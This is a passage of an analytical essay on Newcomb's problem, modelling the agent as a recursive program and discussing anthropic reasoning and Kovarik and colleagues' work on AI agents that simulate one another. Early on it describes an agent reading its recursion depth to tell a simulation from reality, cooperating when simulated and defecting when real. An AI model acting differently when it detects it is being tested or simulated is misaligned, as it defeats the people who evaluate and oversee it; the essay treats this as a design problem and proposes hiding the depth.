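The program still calls itself endlessly in the line that computes `other`, so it needs a depth bound or a fixed point. Since the result of that call doesn't affect the comparison, there is only one fixed point. When s is 1/2 and alpha is 0.01, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.993. Any depth bound of at least 1 gives the same answer, whatever the base case.

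However, an agent that can read its depth argument can tell which run it is in. If the real world calls `choose(10)` and the predictor calls `choose(9)`, the agent can set s to 0 at depth 10 and to 1 at depth 9. It then one-boxes for the predictor, two-boxes in reality and collects 1001. The programmer can prevent this by hiding the depth from the code that sets s, or by stopping the recursion at random.

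The fixed point also depends on how the program weights its runs. If it weighted each run by that run's own payoff, the fixed point would be about 0.50 with s at 1/2 and alpha at 5. The largest payoff, 1001, requires the predictor's run to take one box and the real run to take both, so an agent that overvalues lucky runs bets on its two calls returning different choices.

### Does the run have a point of view?

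Someone who believes that a simulation would have no experiences, and is sure that she has experiences, can conclude that she is the real person. Neal accepts this and says that she should treat the simulation like a statistical forecast, which for him means taking both boxes.

`choose()` can't settle the question this way, because both calls run the same lines on the same input. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, make a similar point about AI agents in general. Such an agent receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle supply an identical stream. The agent doesn't need to be conscious to take this into account, since a programmer could hard-code the reasoning into a simple rule-based system.

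It is less clear whether two identical runs are two agents or one. Neal raises this question about AIs on digital computers. If a duplicate in an identical environment counts as a second conscious being, a computer that performs every operation twice to correct hardware errors might also contain two. If the two calls to `choose()` are a single agent, it makes no sense to ask which run the agent is in. But its choice determines both results, as in substitution, and one-boxing gains 999, so the agent should take one box on either view.

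### Does the simulated agent care about the money?

The program encodes this premise in the payoff line, which counts the real agent's money whether the current run is the real one or the predictor's. If the line counted only money received in the current run, the predictor's run would get nothing from either action. Only the payoff in the real run would then affect the choice, and a causal agent would take both boxes.

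Neal agrees that an indifferent simulated person should reason like this, but he finds the indifference bizarre, because she thinks almost exactly like the real person and is never sure that she isn't the real person. He also argues that if she cared only about "me", she would have no reason to care about her future self, who will be slightly different too. This comparison is doubtful, because a person becomes her future self, whereas the simulation ends without the simulated person becoming the real one.

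But the argument works even if the simulated agent cares only a little about the real one. Suppose the simulated agent values each of the real agent's dollars at c dollars of its own. If s is 1/2, one-boxing is better when c is above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar.

For AI agents, Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated agents care only about the real world, since designers would naturally instruct them to. They point out that a threat to torture the simulated copy, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, would not influence such an agent. The agent would still respond to the prospect of an empty box in the real world.

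### Predictors that never run the agent

Neal now thinks that a moderately good predictor doesn't need simulation. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. This predictor doesn't simulate anyone's reasoning, so s is 0 and Neal recommends taking both boxes. He still holds that about 99.99% accuracy would require a detailed simulation, because a choice can depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks.

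This doesn't carry over to programs. Anyone who knows the formula for the depth-limited agent with independent draws can predict two-boxing every time without running the agent, and will nearly always be right when alpha is high.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that an agent might identify with the prediction even then. If behaviour alone determines whether something is a copy of the agent, a forecast that always equals the agent's action would count as one. This seems implausible, because a formula doesn't weigh up the boxes, and an agent that does has good evidence that it isn't the formula.

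More often, the agent will be unsure how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor runs the agent with probability w and otherwise tosses a coin. To find s, the agent needs a rule for dividing its belief between a world with one run and a world with two. Philosophers discuss such rules using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as before. Thirders say 1/3, since only a third of the awakenings in a long series of experiments would follow heads. Neal sides with the thirders.

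```
halfing:   s = w / 2
thirding:  s = w / (1 + w)
```

If w is 1/2, the predictor is right 75% of the time about an agent that always makes the same choice, and s is 1/4 for halfers and 1/3 for thirders, both far above 1/1001. A halfer takes one box when w exceeds about 0.2%, and a thirder when w exceeds exactly 0.1%, which is also the threshold for substitution. The thirder's agreement with substitution reflects a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein that causal reasoning combined with thirding always permits the policy that is best in advance when all the dependence on the agent comes from exact copies.

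### Counting the runs

The recursion may produce far more than two runs. With random stopping at 0.1 and one self-call per run, there are 10 runs on average. A thirder then has a probability of 0.1 of being the real run and 0.09 of being the run that fills the real box. The remaining 0.81 belongs to deeper runs, which only fill boxes that other runs imagine. These have no effect on the real payoff, since what the agent chooses doesn't depend on the forecast it imagines. The average gain from one-boxing is

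```
1000 × 0.09 − 1 × 0.1 = 89.9
```

So s is no longer a single number, but the agent can choose without one. One-boxing is better if the agent's probability of being the run that fills the real box is more than a thousandth of its probability of being the real run.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* finds a similar ambiguity in the general case. If some number of simulations can reproduce the way a predictor depends on the agent, so can one more, because the predictor can ignore the extra one. Adding it changes the agent's probability of being simulated but not the set of policies open to a causal thirder.

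That set may contain more than one policy. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every run one-boxes with probability p, a simulated run affects the majority only when the other two disagree, so the gain from one-boxing is

```
−1/4 + 3/4 × 2 × p × (1 − p) × 1000
```

The gain is zero when p is about 0.99983. At that value the agent averages eight cents more than if it always took one box, because the real run sometimes takes the extra $1,000 while most of the simulations still one-box. But when p is 0, the gain is −1/4. An agent that expects all its other runs to two-box can't change the majority alone, so every run takes both boxes. With three simulations, a causal agent can therefore know that it is probably simulated and still end up with only $1,000.

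### Agents that watch themselves being simulated

In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't see the predictor's run. Kovarik and colleagues study agents that watch a simulation of themselves before acting. Two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and a device shows them a simulation of their encounter. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real ones still defect, because they have watched a simulation and so know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

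Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, so each simulation can contain another. To keep this from going on forever, the device refuses to run a simulation with some fixed probability, such as 1%:

```
play():
    history = an empty list if flip(0.01), otherwise play()
    actions = what each agent does after seeing history
    return history with actions added at the end
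```

The most deeply simulated pair acts first, having seen nothing. Each pair above it, up to the real pair, watches the pair below and then acts. Only the real pair's actions count towards the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one in which later rounds count for less. Let d be the probability that the device runs a simulation when asked. The real agents see exactly k simulated rounds with probability d^k × (1 − d), so this is the weight of a strategy's behaviour after k rounds in the expected payoff. That behaviour has the same weight in a repeated game where each round counts d times as much as the one before, once the weights are scaled to sum to one. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same expected payoffs in both games.

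This makes cooperation possible. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 if it defects while the other cooperates. An agent is real with probability 1 − d, however many simulations it has watched. If it is real, it gains 2 by defecting. If it is simulated, it loses 2, because the real agents will then defect as well. Cooperation is therefore stable when d is at least 1/2. Halfers and thirders mostly agree about these probabilities, since at most one pair of agents sees any given number of simulations.

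An agent facing a simulation of itself has a causal reason to cooperate, without having to take a side on Newcomb's problem. But that reason depends on how the other agent responds to what it sees. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in the repeated game. Some unfair arrangements are equilibria too, such as one in which an agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

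Cooperation also depends on the agents not knowing that they are real. If the device always ran three simulations, agents who had watched three would know they were real and defect, just as `choose(10)` takes both boxes when it can read its own depth.

Kovarik and colleagues think this uncertainty is easy to maintain in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each write a program that decides how much to give to a charity, and a third person, Cecile, runs the simulations and makes the donations. Each program receives a list of numbers and returns a number, so it can't tell whether its output will determine a real donation or is only part of a simulation. If the programs instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build replicas of the banking systems that the programs couldn't distinguish from the real ones.
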